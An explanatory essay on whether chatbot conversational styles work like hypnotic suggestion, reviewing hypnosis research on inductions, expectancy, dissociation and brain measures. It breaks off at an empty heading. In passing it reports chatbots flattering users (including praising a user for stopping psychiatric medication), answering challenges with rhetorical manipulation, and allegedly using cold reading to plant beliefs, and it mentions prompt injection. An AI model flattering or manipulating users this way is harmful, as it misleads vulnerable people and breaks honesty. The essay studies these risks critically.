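# Do conversational AI styles work as hypnotic suggestion, and who is most susceptible?

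## What are hypnosis and suggestion, and what is being claimed about chatbots?

Hypnosis is a procedure in which one person, the hypnotist, invites another to experience changes in sensation, thought or movement that seem to happen by themselves. Clinicians use it mainly to relieve pain, and psychologists study it in the laboratory. Some writers now apply the word to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language.

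The situation they have in mind is roughly that someone talks to a chatbot for hours at a stretch, and the chatbot adopts the user's phrases, praises the user's thinking and answers with images of thresholds and hidden patterns. After a while, insights seem to the user to arrive by themselves. UCSF (2026), the medical university in San Francisco, described a young woman who encouraged a chatbot to use "magical realism energy" to "unlock" her brother. The chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy and told her, "You're at the edge of something." A hypnotist might say something similar, but whether such words affect a user as a hypnotist's words affect a client depends on what a hypnotist does.

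### The parts of the procedure

Specialists do not agree on a definition of hypnosis. The psychologist Irving Kirsch described it as a procedure in which a health professional or researcher suggests that a person experience changes in sensations, perceptions, thoughts or behaviour, generally after an opening routine called the induction. In 2014 the American Psychological Association's hypnosis division defined it instead as a state of consciousness involving focused attention, reduced awareness of the surroundings and a greater capacity to respond to suggestion. *Hypnosis in a specialist palliative care setting* gives both definitions and calls the lack of an agreed one a barrier to research. A review on cancer pain, *Hypnosis*, cites Montgomery and Schnur (2007), who define hypnosis as an agreement between a hypnotist and a client. By that definition, almost no chatbot users are under hypnosis,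 because they haven't agreed to it.

Kirsch's version is the most useful for thinking about chatbots because a researcher can observe and vary its parts. It includes a context in which both people know that this is hypnosis, and an induction that usually directs attention to the hypnotist's words and invites relaxation. The induction alone makes people only modestly more responsive, and most of the effect comes from the specific suggestions that follow. The effect also depends heavily on the person's responsiveness, which is stable over time. Dramatic effects such as hallucinations occur mostly in the 10 to 15 per cent of people who are high responders.

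In a clinic, the two stages can sound ordinary. *Psychological Neuromodulatory Treatments for Young People with Chronic Pain* describes inductions that consist of counting or relaxation, followed by suggestions. Some suggestions invite the patient to notice where the body feels most comfortable and let that comfort spread, and others offer an image, such as "floating like a big comfortable cloud".

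Laboratory studies of hypnosis often use the heavy-arm suggestion. The hypnotist asks the person to hold one arm straight out, then says something like "your arm is getting heavy, heavier and heavier, as if a weight were pulling it down." These words describe what is happening to the arm, without asking the person to lower it. The person pictures the weight and attends to the strain that any outstretched arm produces, and the strain now feels like the weight. The arm starts to sink. An observer can see how far it sinks, but has to ask whether the person lowered it or it seemed to go down on its own. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* treats this feeling of involuntariness as the central feature common to all hypnotic responding.

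Suggestion is easier to recognize in arm movements than in thoughts. According to *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions*, the altered sense of control has two components, involuntariness and effortlessness. People have to act on purpose in a mental task, so a successful suggestion makes the task feel easy. Using a chatbot involves typing and thinking, so it is much closer to a mental task than to an arm sinking in response to suggestion. Ideas also normally arrive unbidden, so a user's report that insights came by themselves is weaker evidence of suggestion than a report that an arm moved by itself.

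### Persuasion, compliance and placebo

A suggestion is a communication that invites a change in experience or behaviour that is meant to feel as if it happens by itself. Several other kinds of influence can produce the same outward result.

Persuasion changes a belief by giving reasons, or appeals that pass for reasons. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports on a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI's analysis, it responded with more logic, claims to credibility and emotional appeals instead of reconsidering. A consultant who gave in could say afterwards what the arguments had been. This is worrying behavior in a chatbot, but it has little in common with a hypnotic suggestion that your arm is getting heavy.

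Compliance means acting as asked without the corresponding experience, as when someone lowers an arm out of politeness. The classic demonstrations are Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. *Reviewing the Evidence on Psychological Manipulation by Bots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a synthesis of 21 versions with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 per cent obeyed to the end. They could obey without feeling that their hand was moving by itself. The essay reports much weaker effects for subtler techniques. For example, getting someone to agree to a small request before a large one explains about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in compliance.

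Some responses to hypnosis are surely compliance too, with people acting the part. But brain-imaging studies have shown that the more difficult responses, such as suggested paralysis or hallucination, are more than compliance, as the hypnotherapist Burkhard Peter (2024) reports in *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine*.

Hypnotic suggestion is most like the placebo response, in which someone takes an inert pill, expects relief and feels it. In both cases the change seems to happen by itself, and expectation helps to produce it. They usually differ in how the person explains the change, since a placebo patient credits the pill, while a hypnotised person has been openly invited to feel something. The distinction is not sharp, and some researchers regard the hypnotic induction itself as a kind of placebo.

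Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "You see patterns that other people miss." The user may believe it because the chatbot has offered what looks like evidence, or play along because the conversation is pleasant. Or the user may start noticing patterns in number plates and song lyrics without trying. Only the last case is a response to suggestion, but the chat log could look the same in all three.

### From Mesmer to the standard scales

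The problem of telling these influences apart is as old as the field. In the late eighteenth century, the physician Franz Anton Mesmer proposed that a universal magnetic fluid could pass from one person to another and heal. In 1784, a French royal commission under Benjamin Franklin tested the idea on subjects who did not know whether anyone was magnetising them. The effects depended on whether the subjects believed they were receiving the fluid, so the commission attributed them to imagination. Nineteenth-century surgeons used suggestion against pain, and late in that century some doctors considered strong responsiveness a sign of illness. That view faded as psychologists began to study healthy people. In the 1950s, they developed standard scales of hypnotic suggestibility, which let different laboratories compare their subjects for the first time. Peter doubts that Mesmer belongs in this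 history, because Mesmer believed his magnetism was a physical force.

People under hypnosis are awake, and in most procedures they are listening closely. The popular picture of a sleeper who obeys owes much to the word "hypnosis", which comes from the Greek for sleep. *Awake or Sleeping?* recounts how the surgeon James Braid popularised the term in the mid-nineteenth century for what he took to be a sleep-like condition. People under hypnosis also keep their own will. On a view that Peter traces back to the older, authoritarian style of hypnosis, a suggestion takes effect only if the person accepts it and carries it out inwardly. The American Society of Clinical Hypnosis goes further, calling self-hypnosis "the ultimate act of self-control" on its website, as quoted in *Clinical Hypnosis with Children and Adolescents*, though this description is partly promotional. If chatbots do hypnotise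 people, then, those people would be awake and would still have their own will.

### Where a chatbot's style comes from

Chatbots' recognisable manner has several sources. A language model, the program underneath a chatbot, first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further on human judgements of its answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The essay *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* attributes chatbots' flattery to this second stage. It notes that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its model GPT-4o that would praise people with obvious psychotic delusions for stopping their medication. UCSF describes the agreeableness as a deliberate way to keep users engaged. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can train a model to give answers people approve of without setting out to produce flattery.

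Developers also shape a chatbot's manner through a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the conversation. A few lines of it can change the whole tone. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) tested two personalities for ChatGPT's voice mode. One prompt called for a "delightful, spirited, and captivating" speaker who reflected the user's emotions when that felt right. The other called for a formal, composed and efficient speaker who stayed neutral whatever the user felt. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared two chatbots whose prompts were identical except for added wording that made one more sycophantic. The researchers designed the ordinary version to match the sycophancy of consumer products. Participants talked to one or the other for two and a half to four minutes before making a decision. Researchers can therefore vary style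 while holding the underlying model constant, which any serious test of the hypnosis comparison will require.

Reddit users whose posts appear in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) recommend starting a new thread, or even a new account, to get less biased answers. Their experience suggests that a chatbot's style develops partly over time, through its memory of earlier chats with the user. A short laboratory session with a chatbot that has no such memory would miss this effect.

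### Hypnotist or hypnotised?

Two different claims link chatbots with hypnosis. One is that the chatbot acts as the hypnotist. *How AI Manipulates*, a post on LessWrong, makes this claim about a single transcript from July 2025, probably with GPT-4o. The chatbot began with a cold reading, the fortune-teller's trick of seeming to know a stranger, then moved to repeated cycles that, according to the post, planted a desire, memory or belief in the user. The post concedes that the technique was unfamiliar but says "it would count as a form of hypnotic suggestion".

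One commenter objected that the user had invited a role-play and the chatbot had just kept supplying a story that the user seemed to enjoy. The post's author agreed with much of this but replied that a character who treats the situation as real is, in practice, acting with intent. Intent hardly matters for the question of suggestion, though, since a listener's arm can sink in response to a recorded voice, which has no intentions. The relevant evidence would be whether the user felt changes that seemed to happen by themselves, but a transcript contains only what the user chose to type.

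The other claim compares the language model to a hypnotised person. In *Automatic minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) argue that both produce fluent, fitting behaviour by automatic pattern completion. They draw three parallels: responses come from association instead of deliberation; output is poorly monitored, so hypnotised people form false memories and models produce false information; and immediate cues, such as a therapist's suggestion or a user's prompt, override stable knowledge. They extend the comparison to prompt injection, in which hidden text overrides a model's instructions. They call the parallels "functional, not literal", noting that a hypnotised person has experiences and a lifetime of memories, while a model, in their view, has no inner life.

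Riva and colleagues' main evidence for automaticity is the Stroop task, but this evidence is weak. In the task, people name the colour of a word's ink. If the word RED appears in green ink, the habit of reading slows the answer "green", typically by 100 to 200 milliseconds when people answer aloud. Riva and colleagues state that hypnosis increases this interference, citing a 1992 study by Dixon and Laurence. *Hypnotic control of attention in the Stroop task* (MacLeod and Sheehan, 2003) lists several studies that did find more interference in highly suggestible people under hypnosis, and one that did not. But the experimenters in those studies gave no suggestions about the words.

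Once the hypnotist does so, the result reverses. In *Hypnotic Suggestion and the Modulation of Stroop Interference*, Raz, Shapiro and colleagues (2002) tested 16 highly suggestible and 16 less suggestible people. During hypnosis, they suggested that the words would look like a foreign language at a later cue. Interference disappeared in the highly suggestible group but stayed normal in the other. MacLeod and Sheehan had found the same effect in 1985 in one very responsive man, whose interference fell from 93 milliseconds in an ordinary block of trials to about zero when he was hypnotized and told he could not read. Later work has found somewhat smaller reductions. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* (Palfi, Parris and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual reduction at about half.

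So the review's statement fits some studies of hypnosis without a relevant suggestion but is wrong as a general description. That weakens the argument, because people who can stop reading in response to a suggestion have gained a kind of control over an automatic habit. Oddly, Riva and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Raz and others, "Hypnotic suggestion reduces conflict in the human brain", as support for impaired control.

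Even if the parallel is sound, we could learn little about users from it, because it treats the user as the hypnotist and the prompt as the suggestion, and it includes no measurements of people talking to chatbots. The review warns that users read understanding and companionship into a chatbot's output, but they can do that without hypnosis. The claim that needs testing is that the chatbot acts as the hypnotist.

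### Three things the claim could mean

One possible meaning of the claim that a chatbot's style "functions as hypnotic suggestion" is that the style acts as an induction. If so, hours of mirroring, praise and slow imagery would make the user more responsive to any suggestion that followed, even one unrelated to the chat. For example, a suggestion that the user's arm is getting heavy would work better after such a conversation than after a plain one. Real inductions increase responsiveness only modestly, so an accidental one is unlikely to have a large effect.

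Alternatively, the chatbot's statements might themselves be the suggestions. "You're at the edge of something" has roughly the right form: it describes what is happening to the listener, without a reason or a request for action. This reading doesn't require a hypnotic induction. In *Suggestion Reduces the Stroop Effect*, highly suggestible people received the suggestion that the words in the task were meaningless symbols, half of them under hypnosis and half without any induction. The suggestion accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in their Stroop responses either way. But it was deliberate, precisely worded and given to people chosen for their responsiveness, so a vague compliment to an average user is a much weaker candidate for a suggestion.

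Finally, people may mean that the user enters an altered state. Ecstatic Integration, a newsletter, compares the chatbot to an infinite mystical text that knows the reader's name, and argues that deep absorption in it reshapes users' inner narrative until they talk and think like ChatGPT. But people normally pick up a partner's phrases in any long conversation, so talking like ChatGPT is weak evidence of an altered state. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that many hypnosis researchers have stopped asking whether hypnosis is a special trance, because the distinction wasn't empirically useful. Some still use "altered state" loosely for a cluster of features that tend to occur together. In the American Psychological Association's definition, those features are focused attention, reduced awareness of the surroundings and a greater response to suggestion.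 Anyone absorbed in a novel or a chess game has the first two, so only the third would distinguish the chatbot user, and researchers can measure it without deciding whether a trance exists.

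## What does a hypnotic induction do, and how is its effect explained?

Hypnotists usually begin by saying that this is hypnosis. They often ask the client to stare at one spot, then describe in an even voice what the client is probably noticing, such as tired eyes, heavy lids, and outside noises that matter less than the voice. Staring does tire the eyes, so these remarks are mostly true when the client hears them. The hypnotist then says that the client's eyes are closing, which is not true yet, but most people's eyes soon close. The client has now responded to a suggestion that almost anyone would respond to, and has some reason to expect the next one to work too.

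Some test suggestions have the same structure. *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* quotes one from the Harvard Group Scale, a widely used test of hypnotic suggestibility. People interlock their fingers and press their hands together, and the hypnotist tells them how tight their fingers are, which they can feel for themselves. The hypnotist then invites them to wonder whether they could pull their hands apart, and asks them to try.

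In *Nuances and Uncertainties regarding Hypnotic Inductions*, Terhune and Cardeña (2016) divide the inductions used in research into four parts: the announcement that this is hypnosis, instructions that put the person in a receptive frame of mind, relaxation, and instructions to become absorbed in the hypnotist's words and ignore everything else. Psychologists have tested some of these parts separately and found that not all of them matter.

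### Which parts matter

A hypnotic induction doesn't have to be relaxing. In 1976, Éva Bányai and Ernest Hilgard tested one in which volunteers pedalled an exercise bicycle with their eyes open and heard suggestions of alertness instead of drowsiness. Terhune and Cardeña report that inductions of this kind work as well as relaxing ones, although *Active-Alert Hypnosis* (2018), a review of the method, describes differences from the experience of traditional hypnosis as well as similarities. So chatbot users who are wide awake and typing could, in principle, be responding to an induction.

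Researchers have found no measurable added effect from staring at a target. The length of an induction doesn't seem critical either. In a 1970 study, people responded noticeably more after a ten-minute induction than after a one-minute one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other rapid inductions have worked about as well as traditional ones. These findings give little support to the idea that hours of conversation alone make people suggestible, although none of the inductions lasted for hours.

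Instructions about how to think do seem to make an induction more effective. In a 2001 experiment, Richard Brown and others followed a relaxation induction with encouragement to think less critically, encouragement to become absorbed, or more relaxation. Discouraging critical thought raised suggestibility the most, followed by encouraging absorption. Terhune and Cardeña know of no other study that has tried this within an induction, so the finding needs repeating.

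The best-known result comes from *Does 'hypnosis' by any other name smell as sweet?* (Gandhi and Oakley, 2005), which tested people's suggestibility before and after a hypnotic procedure called either "hypnosis" or "relaxation". Suggestibility rose modestly when the procedure was called "relaxation" and much more when it was called "hypnosis". Dell (2023), in *What is the Source of Hypnotic Responses?*, gives the label's effect size as 0.51 for people's behaviour and 1.18 for what they said they experienced, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. Part of the larger figure may be politeness, because people who know they are in a hypnosis study also know what the researcher hopes to hear. The label probably works through what Western audiences believe about hypnosis. Terhune and Cardeña expect it to have no effect, or even to backfire, where the word lacks those associations.

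The series of true remarks and the repetition would be the easiest features for a chatbot to reproduce, but Terhune and Cardeña's review includes no experiment that isolates either. The closest is a 1989 experiment in which Cynthia Wickless and Irving Kirsch told participants that very responsive people might notice the lighting change, then secretly changed it. This gave participants apparent proof that they were good hypnotic subjects, much as they get when their tired eyes close on cue. The trick raised suggestibility, but later studies of the same idea have had mixed results.

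### How much an induction adds

To measure the effect of an induction, researchers give the same suggestions with and without one. *Definitions of Hypnosis and Hypnotizability and Their Relation to Suggestion and Suggestibility*, a joint statement by twelve hypnosis researchers (Kirsch, Cardeña and colleagues, 2011), summarises studies that go back to 1930. Without an induction, people can still experience any suggestion that they can experience after one. Inductions increase suggestibility only slightly, and people's suggestibility scores with and without an induction correlate almost as highly as their scores on two sittings of the same test. The statement compares this to an IQ test, on which people do slightly better if the examiner first establishes rapport with them, though nobody would call the result a measure of rapport.

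One objection was that people in the comparison condition might slip into hypnosis unnoticed. Hilgard and Charles Tart checked this in 1966 by asking participants about their state before and after each suggestion. Fewer than 1 per cent of those told only to imagine the effects reported feeling hypnotised, compared with 32 per cent of those who received an induction. People responded to the suggestions in both conditions.

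*Modification of suggestibility*, on the website Hypnosis and Suggestion, puts the gain across six studies at one to two points on a 12-point scale. The psychologist John Kihlstrom thinks such summaries understate the effect. In an interview with Cosmic Pancakes, a website that covers hypnosis research, he calculated an effect size of 0.80 from data that Clark Hull published in 1933, and said most psychologists "would kill for an effect that large". He gave the same figure for a 1961 study by André Weitzenhoffer and Bernard Sjöberg. For Hilgard and Tart, he gave 0.64 when people are compared with themselves and 0.42 when they are compared with a separate group.

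Some of this disagreement comes from how effect size is calculated. The average gain can be divided by the spread of people's scores or by the spread of their gains. In the 1961 study, scores with and without an induction correlated at 0.79, so gains varied much less than scores did. Kihlstrom seems to have divided by the spread of gains for Hull's data. If he did the same for the 1961 study, his 0.80 would be about 0.5 by the other method, which is a respectable effect but far from the transformation people see in stage hypnosis.

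People also vary widely around the average. In a 1999 study by Wayne Braffman and Kirsch, about 45 per cent of participants became more suggestible after an induction and about 28 per cent became less so. Dell looked at five studies with 618 participants in total and also found that only a minority became more suggestible. Some people had little room to improve because they already responded to nearly every suggestion. Others may have behaved strategically. The gain looks bigger when the hypnosis session comes first, perhaps because participants then hold back in the later test without hypnosis.

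In *Slipping into Trance*, Kirsch, Mazzoni and colleagues (2008) tried to prevent hypnosis in some of their participants. They randomly assigned 136 students either to a standard induction or to instructions to stay alert and to come out of any state that felt hypnotic. On average, the induction group passed 1.73 of seven suggestions and the other group passed 1.20. The groups did not differ reliably in how strongly they felt the effects or how involuntary the effects seemed. The induction group scored slightly higher on both, though, and a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

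Even hallucinations don't require an induction. In *Suggested visual hallucination without hypnosis enhances activity in visual areas*, McGeown, Venneri and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains while suggesting changes in the colours they saw. Highly suggestible people reported seeing the changes with and without an induction, but did a little better with one. People low in suggestibility didn't see them either way. Activity changed in several visual areas of the brain, consistent with what participants reported. McGeown told National Geographic (2011) that participants "have no way of faking" such changes in brain activity.

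These comparisons need the same wording with and without hypnosis, and some haven't used it. *Hypnotic Visual Illusion Alters Color Processing in the Brain* (2000) scanned eight highly suggestible people in and out of hypnosis. Under hypnosis, the researchers asked them to experience a grey pattern as coloured. Outside hypnosis, they asked them to "remember" the colour, for fear that the original wording would hypnotise them. Any difference between the two conditions could therefore have come from the wording. When Kirsch and colleagues gave ten highly suggestible students identical wording with and without hypnosis, the students reported similar colour changes in both conditions, and none reported feeling hypnotised without the induction.

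A 2012 study by Michael Connors and others is a striking exception to the modest gains. The researchers suggested to people that they would see a stranger in the mirror instead of themselves. According to Terhune and Cardeña, this suggestion was eight times more effective after an induction. In an earlier study of suggested delusions, people responded about as often without an induction, but more slowly. So inductions may matter more for suggestions of false beliefs than for suggestions that an arm is heavy, which is relevant to concerns about chatbots. But both studies used formal inductions followed by deliberate suggestions, and they differed in how much difference the induction made.

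### Direct and indirect wording

Much of hypnosis's reputation for subtlety comes from the American psychiatrist Milton Erickson, who favoured an indirect, permissive style. A direct hypnotist says, "Your hand is getting lighter," while an Ericksonian might say, "You may begin to notice that one hand feels lighter than the other, or perhaps it will take a little longer." The second sentence fits whatever happens and contains no command to resist. In 1975, Richard Bandler and John Grinder, the founders of neuro-linguistic programming, published a book on Erickson's language patterns, and people have claimed ever since that these patterns are especially powerful.

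Controlled comparisons don't support these claims. Terhune and Cardeña, citing a 1993 paper by Steven Jay Lynn and others, report that indirect inductions have shown no advantage over direct ones in raising suggestibility. One study found that the two styles produced similar changes in consciousness during the induction, and a later one found that the direct style produced more. Erickson's own research doesn't support the claims either. Dell notes that Erickson, who reported on 300 people in 1932, had been unable to produce extreme suggestibility.

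The tone of an induction may still make some difference. The Carleton scale, another standard test, uses an induction that stresses that people keep full control and respond only if they are willing to cooperate. In an early comparison, it worked as well as a traditional induction. In a later one, more people scored low after the Carleton induction, and they felt less deeply hypnotised and more rational. If anything, reminding people of their own control seems to weaken their response. These findings don't support the fear that a chatbot's gentle "you may be starting to notice" is harder to resist than a plain statement.

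### Theories that divide the mind

Researchers broadly agree on these findings but explain them differently. Every theory has to account for how someone can lower an arm and feel that it sank on its own.

In Hilgard's 1977 neodissociation theory, the mind is a set of subsystems under an executive that normally directs them and is aware of what they do. After a suggestion that the arm is heavy, one subsystem lowers the arm, but the executive does not register the intention, so the arm seems to move by itself. Some of the best evidence comes from amnesia. After a suggestion to forget, people can't consciously recall what happened under hypnosis, but the memory still shows up on tests that don't require conscious recall. Kihlstrom adds in the Cosmic Pancakes interview that this is more than ordinary suppression, because thoughts people try to suppress tend to rebound, and suggested amnesia produces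 no such rebound.

Hilgard also relied on the "hidden observer", a part of the person that seems to watch the suggested response from outside. This evidence is weaker, because a hypnotist generally has to ask for the observer, and a suggestible person may report one just because they were asked. The theory also doesn't explain how a few words create the division.

Dissociated control theory, which Erik Woody and Kenneth Bowers proposed in the 1990s, goes further, claiming that the induction weakens executive control itself, so that the hypnotist's words can trigger a movement directly. According to the theory, the arm feels as if it is sinking by itself because the movement is largely outside executive control. In support, several studies have found that an induction impairs selective attention in highly suggestible people but not in others. In two further samples, sustained attention suffered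 only in highly suggestible people who were also prone to dissociation. One of those studies used a relaxation procedure that never mentioned hypnosis, so a procedure can evidently affect some people's attention without being labelled hypnosis, but this does not show that it made them more suggestible.

Suggestions can improve control, as when they eliminate Stroop interference, and this is evidence against dissociated control theory. *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* adds that suggestions can boost working memory, and that brain recordings show people relying heavily on advance preparation, which would be odd if their executive system weren't working. These improvements don't strictly contradict the evidence of impairment, since the impairments follow an induction alone and the improvements follow specific suggestions. The theory may describe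 what inductions do to a minority of people fairly well but explain suggestion in general poorly.

### Expectation

According to Kirsch's response expectancy theory, hypnosis works much like a placebo. People who expect their arm to become heavy without any effort may feel it become heavy. On this account, an induction works because it persuades people that they will respond automatically.

Kirsch and Lynn extended this into response set theory in 1998. A response set is a readiness to act in a certain way in a certain situation. Much everyday action depends on such readiness, as when a driver brakes at a red light without first deciding to. In hypnosis, the suggestion and the expectation together prepare the response, and the situation triggers it. The person may be acting intentionally without noticing the intention, and the situation encourages them to explain the movement as something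 that happened by itself. The theory requires neither a special state nor weakened executive control.

Expectancy theory fits the labelling experiment very well. It also fits a 1970 finding that people became more responsive after watching others respond strongly, and it explains why many different inductions work about equally well. Kihlstrom repeats a story about George Estabrooks, a psychologist who recorded his induction on a gramophone record in the 1920s. Estabrooks once put on the wrong record, left the room, and came back to find his subject deeply hypnotised after listening to a Swiss yodeller. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the theory well.

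Expectation seems to explain much of the effect, but not all of it. The label "hypnosis" seems to increase responses more than the rest of the procedure does, at least for people who share the usual beliefs about hypnosis. People's predictions also correlate with their responses. But attempts to raise responses by raising expectations have had mixed results, and Terhune and Cardeña think some writers have overstated the role of expectation.

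The figures in *Slipping into Trance*, by Kirsch and colleagues, also fit the theory poorly. Just before the suggestions, the induction group expected to respond to about 3.0 of them and the other group to about 3.4. They passed 1.73 and 1.20, respectively. Both groups expected far more than they achieved, and the group with slightly higher expectations did worse. Expecting a response may help, but people also need some ability to produce it.

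### Acting without knowing it

Cold control theory, which Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner published in 2007, explains the effect through people's awareness of their own intentions. It builds on the philosopher David Rosenthal's theory that a mental state is conscious only when the person has a further thought about being in it. Rosenthal called these further thoughts "higher-order thoughts", or HOTs, so control without an accurate HOT is "cold".

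In the arm example, the person forms an intention to lower the arm, and that intention causes the movement as usual. A second thought normally accompanies the intention, roughly "I am lowering my arm". A highly suggestible person instead has an inaccurate thought, "my arm is sinking". The movement is the same in both cases, so hypnosis should not give people any ability they lack when they act deliberately.

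A 2021 experiment by Bence Palfi and others tested this with the Stroop task. Highly suggestible people either received the suggestion that the words were meaningless or deliberately imagined that they were. Both methods reduced interference equally, but responding to the suggestion felt more involuntary. In the Cosmic Pancakes interview, Kihlstrom accepts the result but points out that the instructions also differed, since one set described something happening and the other told people to do something. He also thinks the result fits neodissociation theory equally well, which is fair, because in both theories people keep control but lose awareness of it.

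If suggestible people are poor at noticing their intentions, then meditators, who practise watching their own minds, should be less suggestible. Penazzi and De Pisapia (2022), in *Direct comparisons between hypnosis and meditation*, describe a study in which experienced meditators scored lower on suggestibility than a comparison set of 500 people. In another study, highly suggestible people were slower than meditators to notice an intention to move. However, these differences may have existed before the meditators began to practise. Penazzi and De Pisapia also cite a study in which brief meditation training did not change responsiveness to hypnosis.

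### Simulation and adaptation

A newer theory describes what the brain might be doing during a suggested response. Anoushiravan Zahedi, Lynn and Werner Sommer set it out in *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions*. They start from predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and mainly processes the errors in its predictions. An error changes what the person perceives only as far as the brain treats it as reliable. In a much simplified form:

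perception = prediction + w × (sensory signal − prediction)

Here w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the brain relies on the senses rather than on its prediction. Suppose someone holds out an empty hand and vividly imagines a one-kilogram bag hanging from it. The prediction is 1 kilogram and the sensory signal is 0. If w is 0.9, the person feels only 0.1 kilograms. If w falls to 0.4, the same person feels 0.6 kilograms.

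In the theory, simulation supplies the prediction and adaptation lowers w. Simulation means imagining a sensation closely enough to set off some of the brain activity that the real sensation would cause. Adaptation is the fading of a response to something prolonged, as when people stop noticing their clothes, and Zahedi and the others argue that people can also weaken signals through their own mental processes. The brain does something similar during ordinary movement, when it predicts the feel of a moving limb and discounts the evidence that the limb is still. A third process, learning through simulation, lets people rehearse a response to a future cue, which would help explain suggestions that take effect after hypnosis has ended.

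The colour experiments fit this theory. In the small study by Kirsch and colleagues, students reported seeing more colour when they tried to add it to a grey pattern than when they tried to drain it from a coloured one, so the suggestion affected their reports more than the picture did. But imagination can't be the full explanation. *Beyond imagination* (2021) compared hypnotic hallucinations with deliberate mental images and found that the hallucinations produced more lateralised brain activity, meaning activity that favours one side of the brain. Adaptation might explain the difference, but so might other things. A 1999 study is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it found that people responded more to some suggestions when the induction didn't tell them to imagine things that would bring about the response. Because the theory combines several processes in varying proportions,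 it will be hard to test until someone specifies those proportions in advance.

### Is there a hypnotic state?

These theories reflect an old dispute about whether hypnosis is a distinct state of consciousness. The consensus statement by Kirsch and colleagues lists a range of positions. Some researchers think suggestions need a hypnotic state to work, while others think only difficult suggestions, such as hallucinations, require it. Those furthest from the first view accept that people feel altered, but think this feeling is itself a response to suggestion and doesn't influence their other responses.

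An experiment with a minimal induction shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Etzel Cardeña removed the relaxation and imagery and kept only a count from 1 to 30 and a suggestion to go into hypnosis. Highly suggestible people still reported marked changes in consciousness, while people low in suggestibility did not. A state theorist can say that the state appeared without any coaching about what it should be like. A sceptic can reply that "go into hypnosis" is itself a suggestion to feel altered, and that highly suggestible people responded to it as they do to other suggestions.

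Researchers have looked for a physical marker of the hypnotic state with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In *Ongoing Dynamics of Peak Alpha Frequency Characterize Hypnotic Induction*, Landry, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2024) recorded 40 people of high or low suggestibility before and after an induction. They measured how much several features of the signal varied over time. None of these measures distinguished the two groups before the induction, and only one did afterwards. The frequency of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about 8 to 13 cycles a second, had become more variable in the highly suggestible group.

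The effect was weak. The classifier scored 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it would rank a random pair of people correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The experimenters also knew who was highly suggestible while they read out the induction, and they collected no reports of what participants experienced. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found that the feature that best distinguished the groups was present outside hypnosis, so it looks more like a lasting trait than a hypnotic state.

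Lucas, Aime and colleagues (2025), in *On the state—nonstate theory of hypnosis*, used EEG to compare how brain regions worked together in 16 highly suggestible people and 16 people low in suggestibility. Only the highly suggestible group experienced the induction as an altered state, but the brain measures changed in a similar pattern in both groups. They conclude that hypnosis without specific suggestions falls within the normal range of waking consciousness. State theorists still have to find a brain marker of a distinct hypnotic state, though this study can't rule one out, because it had 32 participants and used one family of measures.

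Dell rejects both sides and thinks that people have a natural ability to alter their own experience, that some have a great deal of it, and that neither hypnosis nor suggestion is needed to use it. Peter Lush, Dienes and others call this ability phenomenological control and think people may use it in everyday life when it suits their goals. This would explain why an induction changes suggestibility so little. It explains the effect of the label "hypnosis" less well, unless people mainly take the label as permission to use an ability they already have.

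### What the theories predict for chatbots

A chatbot that never mentions hypnosis lacks the best-supported part of an induction. Expectancy theories therefore predict little change in general suggestibility, even after a long conversation. The modest rise in Gandhi and Oakley's "relaxation" group is a rough guide to the size of change to expect, although those people went through a real hypnotic procedure. A chatbot could still create a narrower expectation, for example by saying that the next insight will come without effort. The user might then have effortless insights but respond no more than before to a suggestion that their arm is heavy. Users who have read that chatbots hypnotise people should be more affected than users who haven't.

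Dissociated control theory predicts that a conversation will make users more suggestible only if it weakens their self-monitoring. This seems more plausible after hours of soothing talk late at night than while someone is composing arguments and checking the replies. If the theory is right, users who become more suggestible should also do worse on tests of attention. In neodissociation theory, the AI's style matters less because the capacity to divide awareness belongs to the user.

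Cold control theory suggests that users' beliefs about where their thoughts come from matter. If a chatbot tells someone that an idea "came through" them, they may become less aware that they worked it out themselves. Users could then report more feelings of involuntariness without acting on suggestions any more than before. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that kept asking users how they reached their conclusions should make such experiences less common.

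On the simulation-adaptation account, long, vivid imagery would matter more than praise or agreement, and would mostly affect the experience the user was imagining. The theory assumes a willing and cooperative person, so someone deep in a role-play is more likely to be affected than someone asking for a recipe. If Dell is right, the chatbot only provides an occasion for users to produce the experience themselves. A user who longs to feel a hidden intelligence may be able to produce that feeling, but would be no more suggestible afterwards.

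According to stronger versions of state theory, an AI's conversational style could work as hypnotic suggestion only if the user entered a hypnotic state, and the user would presumably notice something unusual. The 1966 figures give little support for this happening, since few people felt hypnotised when they were only imagining things.

These predictions overlap, and nearly all of them are compatible with chatbots leaving suggestibility unchanged. But a clear rise in suggestibility without any change in users' expectations would count against the expectancy theories, and if users' attention had also suffered, dissociated control would be the natural explanation.

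## How is hypnotic suggestibility measured?

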